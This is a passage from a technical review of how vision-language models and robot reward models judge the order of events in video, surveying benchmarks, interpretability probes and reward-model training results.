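| Videos with hard negatives | 22.8 | 11.7 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| The same with keep loss | 19.8 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| The same with keep and pair loss | 23.7 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 4.4 |

Every version is below chance on all three scores. The full method doubled the number of object pairs it got right, from about 10 to 20 out of 160, but barely changed the result on the order of actions. The improvement came mostly where the test resembles the training, since object pairs include changes of state, such as water turning into ice, which are more like a door opening than like one event following another.

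As with CLIP on Winoground, a group score this far below chance can result from a weak matching signal and doesn't mean that the model has the order backwards. A pair passes only if the matching signal, *d*, is positive and outweighs both the preference for one video, *r*, and the preference for one caption, *c*. With random similarities, *d* would be the largest of the three in a third of pairs. But two real clips differ in lighting, framing and how clearly they show the people in them, so *r* is often large, while *d* is usually tiny. If *d* were the largest in only 8% of pairs and had the right sign in half of those, the group score would be 4%, close to the original model's score. Reversing the model's choices wouldn't help, because *r* or *c* would still outweigh *d* in most pairs.

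This also helps explain why the original model passes the video score on 32% of RTime pairs but on only 8.2% of Vinoground pairs. An RTime clip and its reversed copy contain the same frames, which keeps *r* small, so even a weak signal can decide the comparison. An agent's attempts at a task are more like Vinoground's clips in this respect, because they differ in many ways besides order.

The two tests also use different kinds of captions. RTime's opposite captions usually contain different verbs, and a linear probe can separate captions of opposite actions almost perfectly (99.8%) in the first layer of the network. "The man eats then watches TV" and its reverse contain the same words, so word choice can't distinguish them. Oyama and colleagues did not report how far apart such captions are. Their finding that the text side is sound and the video side is weak therefore applies only to motion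 direction, and the text side may also be weak for event order.

The training also contained few examples that require a model to track the order of events. TARA's hard negatives swap verbs, and the pair loss compares clips with their reversals. The shuffled clips do disturb the order of events, but a model can reject them for their jerky motion without registering which event came first. The joined clips from *Test of Time*, in which two events swap places and each plays forwards, would be closer to what Vinoground tests. The keep loss might protect ordinary retrieval during training on these clips, but Oyama and colleagues did not try that combination.

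## How well generative models answer order questions

The best generative models of late 2026 rarely get the order of two actions wrong when a few video frames establish it, and they usually recognize when the frames don't. Many open-weight models order the actions nearly as well but guess when the evidence is missing. Both findings come from EvOrderBench, which Feng and colleagues released in November 2026.

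### Frames that settle the order

EvOrderBench has 579 event families. Each consists of a real recording of someone handling objects, a question about which of two actions came first, and four sets of frames. Suppose someone puts an apple and then a banana on a tray. One four-frame set includes the moment when only the apple is on the tray, which shows the order. Another four-frame set shows only the empty tray and the tray with both fruits, so the correct answer is "unclear". Two six-frame sets each add two frames to this unclear set. One adds the missing moments, which show the order, and the other adds more views of the start and end, so the correct answer is still "unclear".

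A model can't pass by answering "unclear" whenever it receives few frames, because sets of the same size have different correct answers. In the prompt, Feng and colleagues tell the model that neither action necessarily happened, and that it should name one only if the images establish the order. They ask each question twice, swapping the answer letters the second time, which gives eight answers per family.

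The table gives selected results in percent. "With reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Correct order, when the frames establish it | Correct "unclear", when they don't | All eight answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 97.7 | 96.9 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning | 96.8 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0 | 83.3 | 67.5 |
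| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0 | 69.5 | 33.0 |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 21.6 | 19.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Always answering "unclear" | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.2 |

LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B is the weakest at withholding an answer. It almost never says "unclear", so its 3.1% must come mostly from 22 unusual families in which all four sets of frames happen to settle the order.

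MiniCPM-V4.7 answers 92.3% of questions correctly when its four frames show which event came first, but only 24.7% when they don't and the correct answer is "unclear". A test without the "unclear" option would have made it look almost as good as Gemini 4 Argon. Across the sixteen open-weight configurations, accuracy on the two kinds of question was only weakly correlated (0.26).

### Why one visible action draws an answer

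The order is unclear when the frames show neither action, only one, or both without showing which came first. The next table gives the percentage of correct "unclear" answers in each case.

| Model | Neither action shown | One action shown | Both shown, order missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 91.5 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 91.0 | 50.8 | 67.1 |
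| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 79.6 | 52.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, without reasoning | 74.4 | 6.5 | 24.4 |

These columns mostly compare different recordings, so Feng and colleagues made 1,053 more inputs that keep the recording and question fixed and change only which actions are visible. Showing one action instead of neither lowered the rate at which models correctly withheld an answer by 19 to 75 points in the open models and by 4 to 9 points in the closed ones. The exception among the open models was LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, which almost never withheld an answer even when neither action was visible.

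Feng and colleagues asked six models without reasoning, in a separate question, which actions the frames established. Even when they correctly answered that the frames established only one action, five of the six still put both actions in order in 69% to 100% of cases. So the models don't seem to give an order just because they wrongly think they have seen the second action. They seem to answer when the frames are relevant to the question, even if the frames don't show enough to answer it.

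The models also tend to say that the visible action came first. Depending on the model, 52% to 88% of the unsupported answers put it first, while it actually came first in 52.6% of these cases.

The unsupported answers are still better than random. When a model chose the same action under both letter assignments, it was right in 58% to 84% of families, compared with 41% to 63% when it had only the text. The frames evidently contain hints, such as one object lying on top of another. A forced-choice test would count these guesses as knowledge of the order.

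### What reasoning changes

Feng and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3.8-27B weights, so differences in training can't explain the gains from reasoning. Reasoning doubled the share of families with eight correct answers. It didn't make the models much more cautious in general, since "unclear" answers to answerable questions rose by at most 4 points in the four pairs they compared. A stricter prompt was less selective, raising Gemma 4 12B's correct withholding from 68.3% to 94.5% but reducing its ordering accuracy from 56.6% to 18.8%.

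Reasoning also makes the model's answers about order more consistent with its answers about which actions are present. When Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered that one of the two actions was missing, it still gave an order for them in 69% of cases without reasoning and 13% with reasoning.

Reasoning models do badly on clips that begin after the first action. For example, if the first frame already shows an apple on the tray and a banana arrives later, the models tend to infer that the apple was placed first. The benchmark counts this as wrong because the question covers only actions within the clip, and nobody places the apple during it. Open models with reasoning avoided this inference in only 11% to 57% of such cases, compared with 80% to 94% for the closed models. Counting it as an error is fair under the stated rules, but the inference could be useful to a robot deciding whether to add the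 banana.

### Weaker results from 2025 and early 2026

Models do much worse on older benchmarks, which mostly tested older models. Song, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced TempVS in *Burn After Reading*. It uses sequences of about five pictures from cartoons, films and photo albums. They tested 38 models, including GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. In one task, models judge whether a statement such as "E1 happened before E2" is true of the pictures, and guessing would score 50%. The best model, a version of InternVL2.5, scored 60.3% and GPT-4o 58.3%, while people scored 82.5%. In another task, models read a story and choose the right order for shuffled pictures from five options. GPT-4o scored 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while the best model scored 54% and people 78%.

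Even when GPT-4o had matched every event to the right picture, it judged only 60.1% of the true-or-false statements correctly, so its problem wasn't recognition. The better models also tended to answer "true". When a statement listed two events without a word like "then", the top five models accepted 73% of the correct orders but rejected only 34% of the wrong ones. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step added 11 points on picture ordering but only 2 on the two-event statements.

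Song and colleagues removed statements that at least two of three text-only models judged correctly. This makes it harder to guess from the text, but it probably also leaves a larger share of items where the answer that sounds more likely is wrong. The scores may therefore understate how well the models would do on ordinary statements.

These scores don't show how well current models perform. On a small picture-ordering task in *Plan-Bench*, a planning benchmark from October 2026, Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.5% and Kimi-K3 90.0% (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The task's questions differ from those in TempVS, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

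Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi (2026), in *MATEO*, studied which recipe steps must come first, rather than which steps did come first. They took 300 professionally edited recipes, with a picture for each step, and had crowdworkers link the steps that depend on each other. The model is given two steps and has to classify the first as required before the second, required after it, or independent of it, meaning the two can be done in any order.

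The consistency test presents every pair twice, with the steps swapped the second time. If the right answer is "before", the model must answer "before" the first time and "after" the second. For independent steps, it must answer "independent" both times. A model that always follows the recipe's printed order therefore fails. GPT-5.1 scored 74%, though it was tested on only a fifth of the test set. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 68%, InternVL3.5-38B scored 59%, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 22% at best.

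Even the better scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "independent" would score about 61% on the test set's 1,573 independent and 993 dependent pairs. The stronger models also identified many dependent pairs, but the overall percentage hardly shows it. Prompting also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.1 scored 29% without an explanation of the task.

### Scores that don't require order

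A model can do well on questions about time without using the order of the frames. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, shuffled and reversed the frames in eight standard video benchmarks and found that the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B often fell only slightly or not at all. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding*, built tests for two other sources of error, relying on how events usually unfold and relying on language alone.

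*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) measures how much of a score depends on frame order by giving models a blank video, a single repeated frame, shuffled frames and the full video. On TempCompass, a common benchmark, models answered about half the questions about actions correctly from blank frames, when chance was 29%. Questions about speed required several frames, since the full video added 11 points over a single frame, but shuffling those frames lowered scores by at most 5 points. In questions about event order, the first frame alone can reveal the answer because it shows which event is under way at the start.

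### The reversal-drop test

A model that uses order can get it from the sequence in which the frames arrive or from position codes, which are numbers attached to each frame's tokens to mark their place in the sequence. The two normally agree, but Rahman's test feeds in the frames from last to first while each frame keeps its original code. If a background changes from pink to blue, the model receives the blue frames first, but the codes still mark the pink frames as earlier.

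The reversal-drop is the accuracy lost under this conflict:

$$D=\text{accuracy}(\text{normal video})-\text{accuracy}(\text{reversed images, forward codes})$$

*D* is ambiguous by itself. A large drop could mean that the model follows the images or that the conflict confuses it, and a small drop could mean that it follows the codes or ignores order altogether. Rahman therefore counts how often the model gives each of the two answers in cases where reversing the video also reverses the correct answer. The table shows these percentages for two models with 8 billion parameters.

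| Model and question | Everything reversed: reversed answer | Only images reversed: reversed answer | Only images reversed: forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, direction of movement (chance 25) | 79 | 65 | 5 |
| Molmo2, direction of movement (chance 25) | 60 | 8 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL, change of scene (chance 50) | 77 | 69 | 32 |
| Molmo2, change of scene (chance 50) | 78 | 15 | 85 |

Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 have similar scores on TempCompass, but Qwen3-VL mostly follows the images, while Molmo2 follows the codes. Both can describe a backwards video when the codes match it, so the reversed footage itself isn't the problem.

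Position codes normally give the correct order, so reading them is not a shortcut like guessing from one frame. Shuffling the video hurts Molmo2's performance too. Relying on the codes would matter if software dropped or rearranged frames and gave them the wrong codes. The test requires access to a model's internals, and Rahman ran it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how GPT-6.1 Sol determines order.

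### How order reaches the answer

Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) introduced the test that puts images and codes in conflict in *Causality Matters*, where they applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Reversing only the codes lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 2 points, while reversing only the images lowered it by up to 15. They attributed this to causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the computation depends on the sequence. Molmo2 lets the tokens of different frames attend to each other in both directions, which may be why it relies on codes instead. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because Rahman found that PerceptionLM, which uses causal attention, falls between the two.

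Shi and colleagues then blocked attention between parts of the input to find how information about order reaches the answer. Blocking attention between frames hurt performance most around layer 10, and blocking attention from the question to the frames hurt it most around layer 15. Blocking attention from the final token to the frames made almost no difference. When the question could attend only to the last of the four frames, scores fell by less than 2 points on most tasks. When it could attend only to the first, scores on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 8 points. So information about order seems to build up from frame to frame, collect in the last one, and reach the answer through the question tokens.

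*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same blocking technique to pairs of Italian sentences about a video, one true and one false. When the sentences differed in a spatial or causal detail, the models took in visual information mainly while processing them. The pattern was less regular for temporal differences, and when a model got the answer wrong, it often favoured the true sentence until the late layers.

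The scoring method mattered even more. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right on 77% of the temporal pairs when it chose between the sentences by letter, but on only 43% when Testa and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to the full sentences. Guessing would give 50%. The low score is partly due to a bias toward certain words. Without the video, the model gave the true sentence the higher probability in 82% of cases where that sentence contained "before", but in only 42% where it contained "after". A reward based on sentence probabilities could therefore be higher for the wrong order even if the same model answers a direct question correctly.

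### Training data that requires order

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, constructed training data whose correct answers depend on the order of the frames. Let $M(V)$ be the frames of a clip without their order. Two answers $c$ and $c'$ to a question $q$ require order if

$$P(M(V)\mid q,c)=P(M(V)\mid q,c')$$

so that the loose frames give no clue which answer is right. A clip of a ball speeding up, for example, has the same frames as a reversed clip of it slowing down. If both kinds of clip are equally common, no model that ignores order can do better than 50% at telling them apart.

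Luan and colleagues made 4,000 synthetic clips on this principle, covering speed, direction, repetition and which of two objects moves first. Training on them raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 7.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 4.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 5.1 for Molmo2-8B. Training on the same clips with shuffled frames changed average accuracy by less than one point.

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B chose "accelerating" or "decelerating" 9% of the time on one set of questions about speed. After training on either ordered clips or the shuffled control clips, it chose one of them about two thirds of the time. Those answers were correct 96% of the time after training on ordered clips and 55% of the time after training on shuffled ones. On *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark of paired videos that Luan and colleagues did not use in designing the method, the share of fully correct pairs rose from 25.0%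 to 42.7%.

Most of the clips concern motion, and speed had the largest specific effect, so the gains are better evidence about motion than about the order of separate events. The method also slightly lowered accuracy on MotionBench, another of the four benchmarks, in all three models, mainly because the models got worse at counting repetitions.

### From an answer to an embedding or a policy

Luan and colleagues also looked for the information inside the untrained models. In Qwen3.5-9B, a linear probe on the video tokens in the middle layers could tell accelerating from decelerating clips with 84% accuracy. A probe on the last token at the final layer, where the model produces its answer, reached 60%, and the model itself chose correctly only 52% of the time. Training raised the last-token probe's accuracy to 85% and the model's to 90%, but barely changed the video tokens. So a network can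 compute the direction of a change without making it available at the point where it produces its answer.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B also loses information about direction in its later layers. Its text score on Vinoground is 18.8%, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B, which generates text answers, scores 67.6% before any extra training. The comparison isn't quite even because the generative model receives both captions at once. But it shows that good answers from one model don't guarantee that a closely related model's single-vector embeddings capture order.

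EvOrderBench scores don't show whether a robot policy will work, because the benchmark asks about two actions that have already happened, while a robot has to choose its next movement. Longer tasks also create more chances for error. An eight-step task has seven pairs of neighbouring steps, and a model that judged each pair correctly 97.7% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right only about 85% of the time.

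## Scoring recorded task videos

A model that answers questions about order correctly could still be a poor supervisor, because a supervisor has to judge how well an attempt followed its instruction. Researchers can test this on recorded videos, which takes much less compute than training an agent with reinforcement learning. Such tests also seem to predict training results fairly well, at least for short tasks. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three simulated tasks using reward models of varying accuracy. The reward models' accuracy on held-out videos had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' performance.

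### The same actions in different orders

Wybitul and colleagues built ViSTa to test whether vision-language models could supervise tasks that can't be judged from the final scene alone. It has more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions: over 3,000 from a simulated home, over 900 from the real world and 53 from the game Minecraft. Level 1 videos show one action, though some of these are complicated, such as heating an apple by putting it in a microwave, turning the microwave on, waiting and taking the apple out. Videos at levels 2 to 8 show two to eight actions in a row. The team made the longer simulated videos by joining clips from ALFRED, an existing dataset of household tasks, so objects sometimes jump or change between clips.

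ViSTa tests order with what it calls permutation problems. Each problem has videos of the same actions in different orders, with two videos at level 2 and three at higher levels. The model scores every video against every description, and the highest-scoring description counts as its answer for that video. In one problem, a video shows someone putting a fork in a sink, turning on the water and picking the fork up again. Another shows the person picking up the fork, putting it in the sink and turning on the water.

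These two videos end differently, with the fork in a hand or in the sink, so a model can tell them apart from the last frame alone. A high score on permutation problems is therefore weaker evidence of tracking order than it seems. A low score is stronger evidence that a model fails to track order, because it did poorly even with this shortcut available.

The three tested models produce their scores in different ways.

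| Model | Frames per video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | Cosine similarity between the description and the average of the frame embeddings |
| ViCLIP, a smaller embedding model made for video | 8 | Cosine similarity between the description and the video embedding |
| GPT-4o | 16 | A written score from 0 to 5 for each description, with exactly one highest |

GPT-4o first describes each frame. In a second conversation it gets only those descriptions, without the images. It breaks each candidate description into steps, matches the steps to frames and then gives its scores. The prompt states that the order of actions matters more than getting the exact object right, so GPT-4o knows what to look for, but it can't recover a moment that its own frame descriptions left out. (The Minecraft videos used somewhat different prompts.)

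Wybitul and colleagues then standardize the scores. If $s_{v,k}$ is the raw score of video *v* with description *k*, they compute

$$p_{v,k}=\frac{e^{s_{v,k}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{v,i}}},\qquad \hat s_{v,k}=\frac{p_{v,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $p_{v,k}$ for description *k*. This greatly improved the results, most likely because it removes a model's general preference for one description. With two videos and two descriptions, the model now gets both right whenever the matching signal *d* is positive, however strongly it favours one caption. Someone using the model as a reward would need a similar collection of other attempts to standardize against.

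On the permutation problems, CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always gives the same answer. GPT-4o did much better on short tasks, but its score began to fall after four actions and had roughly halved by eight. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (how often an answer is right when the model gives it) with recall (how often the model gives that answer when it should).

ViSTa's most useful control is a second type of multi-step problem, which Wybitul and colleagues call general. Each has a base video and eight variants that share some or none of its opening steps and then differ. CLIP did well on these problems, and its score didn't drop as the videos grew to eight actions, even though it averages its frames and so discards their order. Success on general problems doesn't show that a model understands order, because it can match "open a drawer, then pick up a banana"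 by noticing the banana. More frames and larger models improved the results, which also suggests that these problems mainly test recognition. A developer who tested a reward model only on these problems could easily conclude, wrongly, that it follows sequences.

GPT-4o's decline could have causes other than order. Sixteen frames leave only two per action in an eight-action video. GPT-4o did well enough with the same number of frames on the general problems, but spotting one wrong step takes fewer informative frames than working out all eight. GPT-4o also had trouble recognizing heating and cooling in single-action videos. The decline was clear only in the simulated home, where recognition seems to be harder. In one small comparison, no model made a mistake on nine real videos of someone picking an object from a table, but every model made at least one on the simulated versions.

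All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The EvOrderBench results suggest that current models would do better on short permutation problems, but provide less evidence about tasks with eight actions.

### Checking one video against one instruction

In ViSTa, a model can pick the best of several descriptions, but a supervisor usually has one instruction and must decide whether the attempt satisfies it. *EgoTV* (Hazra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this decision with first-person videos from simulated kitchens. It combines six sub-tasks (heat, clean, slice, cool, pick, and place) into 82 tasks, and the videos last 84 seconds on average.

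The descriptions use "and", "then", "before" and "after", so some steps have a fixed order and others don't. Each task has 2.4 correct sequences on average. The final state often doesn't show the order, since an apple is clean and hot whether it was cleaned or heated first. The planning program used to make the videos works towards a final state, so to enforce the order, Hazra and colleagues had to make the earlier step a precondition of the later one.

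They also propose a method, Neuro-Symbolic Grounding (NSG), that handles order explicitly. A language model turns the description into a graph of sub-tasks with arrows for the required orders, and a program lists every sequence the graph allows. NSG cuts the video into segments of equal length, and trained networks estimate the probability $f(a_j,s_t)$ that segment $s_t$ shows sub-task $a_j$. For each permitted sequence, it then finds the best alignment with the rule

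$$F(j,t)=\max\{\log f(a_j,s_t)+F(j+1,t+1),\;F(j,t+1)\}$$

which either matches sub-task *j* to segment *t* and moves on, or skips the segment. The score for the task is that of its best-fitting sequence.

Suppose a video has three segments, with cleaning in the first and heating in the third. The networks give each sub-task a probability of 0.9 in its own segment and 0.1 elsewhere. For "clean, then heat", the best alignment scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For "heat, then clean", every permitted alignment scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For "clean and heat", NSG tries both sequences and keeps the higher score, 0.81. The networks only have to recognize single sub-tasks, because the alignment rule enforces the order.

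Hazra and colleagues compared NSG with existing models whose final layers they trained on EgoTV. The table gives selected F1 scores in percent.

| Model | New combinations of sub-tasks | New pairings of action and object | New kitchens | Descriptions without details | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip, averaged frames | 49.3 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 16.1 | 52.8 |
| CLIP4Clip, frames in sequence | 56.2 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 17.5 | 55.4 |
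| VideoCLIP | 29.3 | 67.6 | 77.9 | 25.6 | 50.1 |
| VIOLIN with video features | 45.6 | 79.7 | 83.9 | 47.6 | 64.2 |
| NSG | 90.0 | 64.7 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| Similarity of text to true captions | 64.9 | 65.8 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 65.5 |

If half the videos match their descriptions, a model that accepted every video would get an F1 score of 67%, so the existing models' averages are poor. NSG was much better on new combinations of sub-tasks, which are the closest test of order. It did worst on new pairings of action and object, mainly because it often misidentified slicing.

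These scores don't isolate order, however. Hazra and colleagues made the wrong descriptions by either reordering the sub-tasks or replacing some of them, and the F1 score covers both kinds. A model that ignored order could still reject "heated, then cleaned" for a video in which someone cools the apple and cleans it. The two versions of CLIP4Clip use the same frame features, so comparing them gives a rough check. Processing the frames in sequence added 6.9 points on new combinations of sub-tasks and at most 2.3 on the other three tests, which suggests that order helped a little.

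For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the video with a written caption that correctly named the objects and the sub-task in each segment, then compared the caption's embedding with that of the task description. The average was only 65.5%, which shows that identifying the right actions isn't enough. They think part of the reason is that the text encoder, RoBERTa, captures the order of sub-tasks poorly.

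A second dataset, CTV, uses about 2,700 real instructional videos. NSG scored 76.3% on it, not far ahead of the image-text model CoCa, which scored 70.9%. Some of CTV's wrong descriptions put the steps in an order that never occurs in the original data, such as lowering a jack before raising it. A model could learn to reject those without using the video.

### Reward curves for two-action clips

NSG needs the complete video, so it produces a result only at the end. Other methods give a score at every moment. In *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP further on first-person cooking videos using a method called AcTOL. The reward at each moment is still the cosine similarity between the current image and the instruction, but the training makes this similarity follow the order of the frames.

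Write $x_i$ for the similarity of frame *i* to the clip's caption. For each pair of frames *i* and *j*, the ordering loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{-|x_i-x_j|}}{\sum_{k:\,|i-k|\ge|i-j|}e^{-|x_i-x_k|}}$$

so it falls when frames further apart in time also have more different similarities. A second loss keeps the frame embeddings close to a smooth path.

The ordering loss depends only on the distance between frames, so a clip and its reversed copy give the same loss. At the loss's theoretical minimum, the similarity either rises or falls steadily through the clip. Something other than the loss must therefore make it rise as an action is completed, perhaps what CLIP learned about open cupboards in pretraining. The proof also requires gaps larger than 1 between successive distances. Cosine similarities can't produce such gaps over the ten frames that Zhang and colleagues sample from each video, unless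 a temperature scales the similarities up.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward by plotting it for three clips that each contain two consecutive actions. With the instruction "open cupboard", AcTOL's reward rose until the cupboard was open and then declined as the person went on to something else. The rewards from two earlier methods, R3M and DecisionNCE, kept rising. In the other two clips, a person or a robot performs an action and then its opposite, and only AcTOL's reward rose and fell at the right times.

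This is useful, since a reward that keeps rising after the job is done would encourage the wrong behaviour. But each instruction names only one of the two actions, so the test shows only that the model can locate an action in a clip. It doesn't test "open the cupboard, then close it", and it uses just three clips. One could plot separate curves for "open cupboard" and "close cupboard" and see which peaks first, but then the order would come from the comparison, as it does in NSG.

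AcTOL also improved imitation learning. With five demonstrations per task in a simulated kitchen, its average success rate was 42.6%, compared with 28.6% for the best earlier method. The tasks were single actions such as opening a microwave, so they didn't test the order of sub-tasks either.

### Progress and the passage of time

Many newer reward models estimate progress, the share of the task completed so far. A common training target is *t*/*T* for frame *t* of a successful video with *T* frames, so the middle frame counts as 50% complete. But a model can match this target by tracking the time and ignoring the task.

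In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a robot video and asked for the completion percentage at each frame. With the frames in order, the model tended to produce steadily rising numbers, whatever the robot was doing. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames so that the model must judge each one by what it shows, then puts the estimates back in order. The first frame stays in place to show where the video starts, because many videos look equally plausible backwards.

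To evaluate such estimates, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames. VOC is 1 if the values rise throughout the video and −1 if they fall throughout. On 1,000 robot videos from 50 datasets, most of them successful demonstrations, GVL's correlations were mostly well above zero and higher than those of LIV, an embedding model trained for this purpose.

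A high correlation on successful videos doesn't show that a model would detect swapped sub-tasks. The values below, for the instructions "apple, then banana" and "green button, then red", are invented for a hypothetical model that counts the fruit on the tray and treats the red button as the second step.

| Video | Values in the order filmed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty tray, apple, both fruits | 0, 50, 100 | 1 |
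| Empty tray, banana, both fruits | 0, 50, 100 | 1 |
| Idle panel, green pressed, red pressed | 0, 50, 100 | 1 |
| Idle panel, red pressed, green pressed | 0, 100, 50 | 0.5 |

With the fruit, the wrong order gets a perfect correlation. Even if the model gave the banana alone no credit, the correlation would only fall to 0.87. With the buttons, the correlation drops if the model infers from "then red" that the red press marks later progress, because the film shows the presses in the opposite order. So comparing GVL's estimates with the actual frame order could reveal some swaps, including one that no sum of single-image scores can reliably penalize.

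Later results confirm that value-order correlation is a weak measure of how well a model judges attempts. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also measured how well their models' final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. A version trained only to predict progress had a value-order correlation of 0.93 but a tau of 0.31. The full model had almost the same correlation, 0.94, but a tau of 0.64. In another experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B trained on a set of robot failures and corrections had a correlation of 0.73 but a tau of 0.10.

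### Final state or whole course

RoboReward grades only the outcome, which avoids the confusion between time and progress. Lee and colleagues trained two models, based on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, to give each whole robot video a single score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the final state shows no relevant change, and 5 means it meets every requirement.

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so the team had to create failures, either by cutting a successful video short or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, which the video only partly fulfils. GPT-5 mini planned these instructions using a rubric with the rule "judge only the final state". Each instruction had to describe a goal closer to the video's final state than the one below it.

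Under that rule, an instruction with its steps swapped can score as well as the correct one. Suppose a video shows an apple and then a banana going onto a tray. The instruction "banana, then apple" describes the same final tray, so the video deserves a 5 under the rubric, as it does for the correct instruction. The pipeline looks for instructions that deserve 1 to 4, so it would not produce this one. A separate validation prompt instructs the checking model to consider the robot's actions as well as the final state. But validation can only filter the examples from earlier steps, which are unlikely to include an attempt with its sub-tasks in the wrong order.

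Within these limits, the models work well. On 2,831 videos with human-checked scores, RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.89 for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. The benchmark covers short tasks, and Lee and colleagues leave tasks with several stages to future work.

Judging by the final state is also reasonable for many instructions. If the apple and the banana may go on the tray in either order, a final-state score correctly treats both orders equally. The final state can also be easier to judge correctly. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a robot failed to open a drawer, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robotics data, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When they asked it to describe the video, the model wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. A supervisor that judges the whole task has more chances to make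 this kind of mistake. But even a perfect final-state judge would accept every wrong order that ends in the right scene.

Robometer, the model that Liang and colleagues trained on more than a million robot and human videos, does look at the course of an attempt. It estimates progress at each frame from the current and earlier frames, so its score can depend on history. It also compares pairs of videos and predicts which one better follows the instruction. The pairs used in training come from three sources:

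- a better and a worse attempt at the same task
- two videos with different instructions, where the video that doesn't belong to the chosen instruction gets a progress target of zero
- a successful video and a version of it in which part of the action runs backwards

The reversed videos teach the model that progress can be undone. In one example, its progress estimate rose as a robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and fell sharply when the robot dropped it, while RoboReward's estimate stayed high. But a reversed video doesn't show the same sub-tasks done in the other order.

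The pairs with different instructions could in principle teach order. If the data contained demonstrations of both "apple, then banana" and "banana, then apple", the program might pair them and give the wrong one a target of zero. With a million videos, this would hardly ever happen by chance. Liang and colleagues' main tests compare videos with the instructions of other tasks, and failed attempts with successful ones. Neither comparison isolates attempts that do the right sub-tasks in the wrong order. RoboLongR comes closer to testing this by swapping segments of a video.

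Another limit is that Robometer uses a small sample of frames (eight in training). Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts its memory of specific events in very long tasks. If a task had eight sub-tasks, eight frames would provide only one for each.

For a two-stage task, they therefore handle the order outside the reward model. A separate vision-language model splits the instruction into stages, and Robometer's success prediction determines when to move to the next stage. With this setup, reinforcement learning raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 70%. However, the setup doesn't necessarily enforce the order. Suppose the first stage is "put the apple on the tray" and the second is "put the banana on the tray". A robot that places the banana first gets no credit for it at that point. Once it adds the apple, the first stage is complete, and the second may count as complete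 immediately because the banana is already there. To prevent this, the system would have to check that the robot placed the banana after the second stage began.

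## Training policies on vision-language rewards

As early as 2023, Rocamonde et al. and Baumli et al. trained working policies using reinforcement learning on CLIP rewards. All of their tasks were about reaching a certain state, though, so the results don't show whether such rewards can teach a policy to perform steps in a particular order.

### Early tasks

One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each humanoid pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot was in the right pose for at least half of the time steps, however it got there. The robot put its hands on its hips in only 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. The robot learned to kneel only with rewards from the largest of the four CLIP models they compared.

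Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find an object in a simulated house, lift it, or place it near another object. Other agents opened apps on a simulated Android phone. Placing an object takes two steps, but the agent has to pick it up first, so a reward for the final scene is enough.

In the phone task, the goal sentence "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". The researchers think this is because CLIP learned from image captions, so a description of the result helps more than an action verb. The same change in the fruit task would turn "put the apple on the tray, then the banana" into "a tray with an apple and a banana", so the reward model would receive a sentence that no longer specifies the order.

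### Closing an empty drawer

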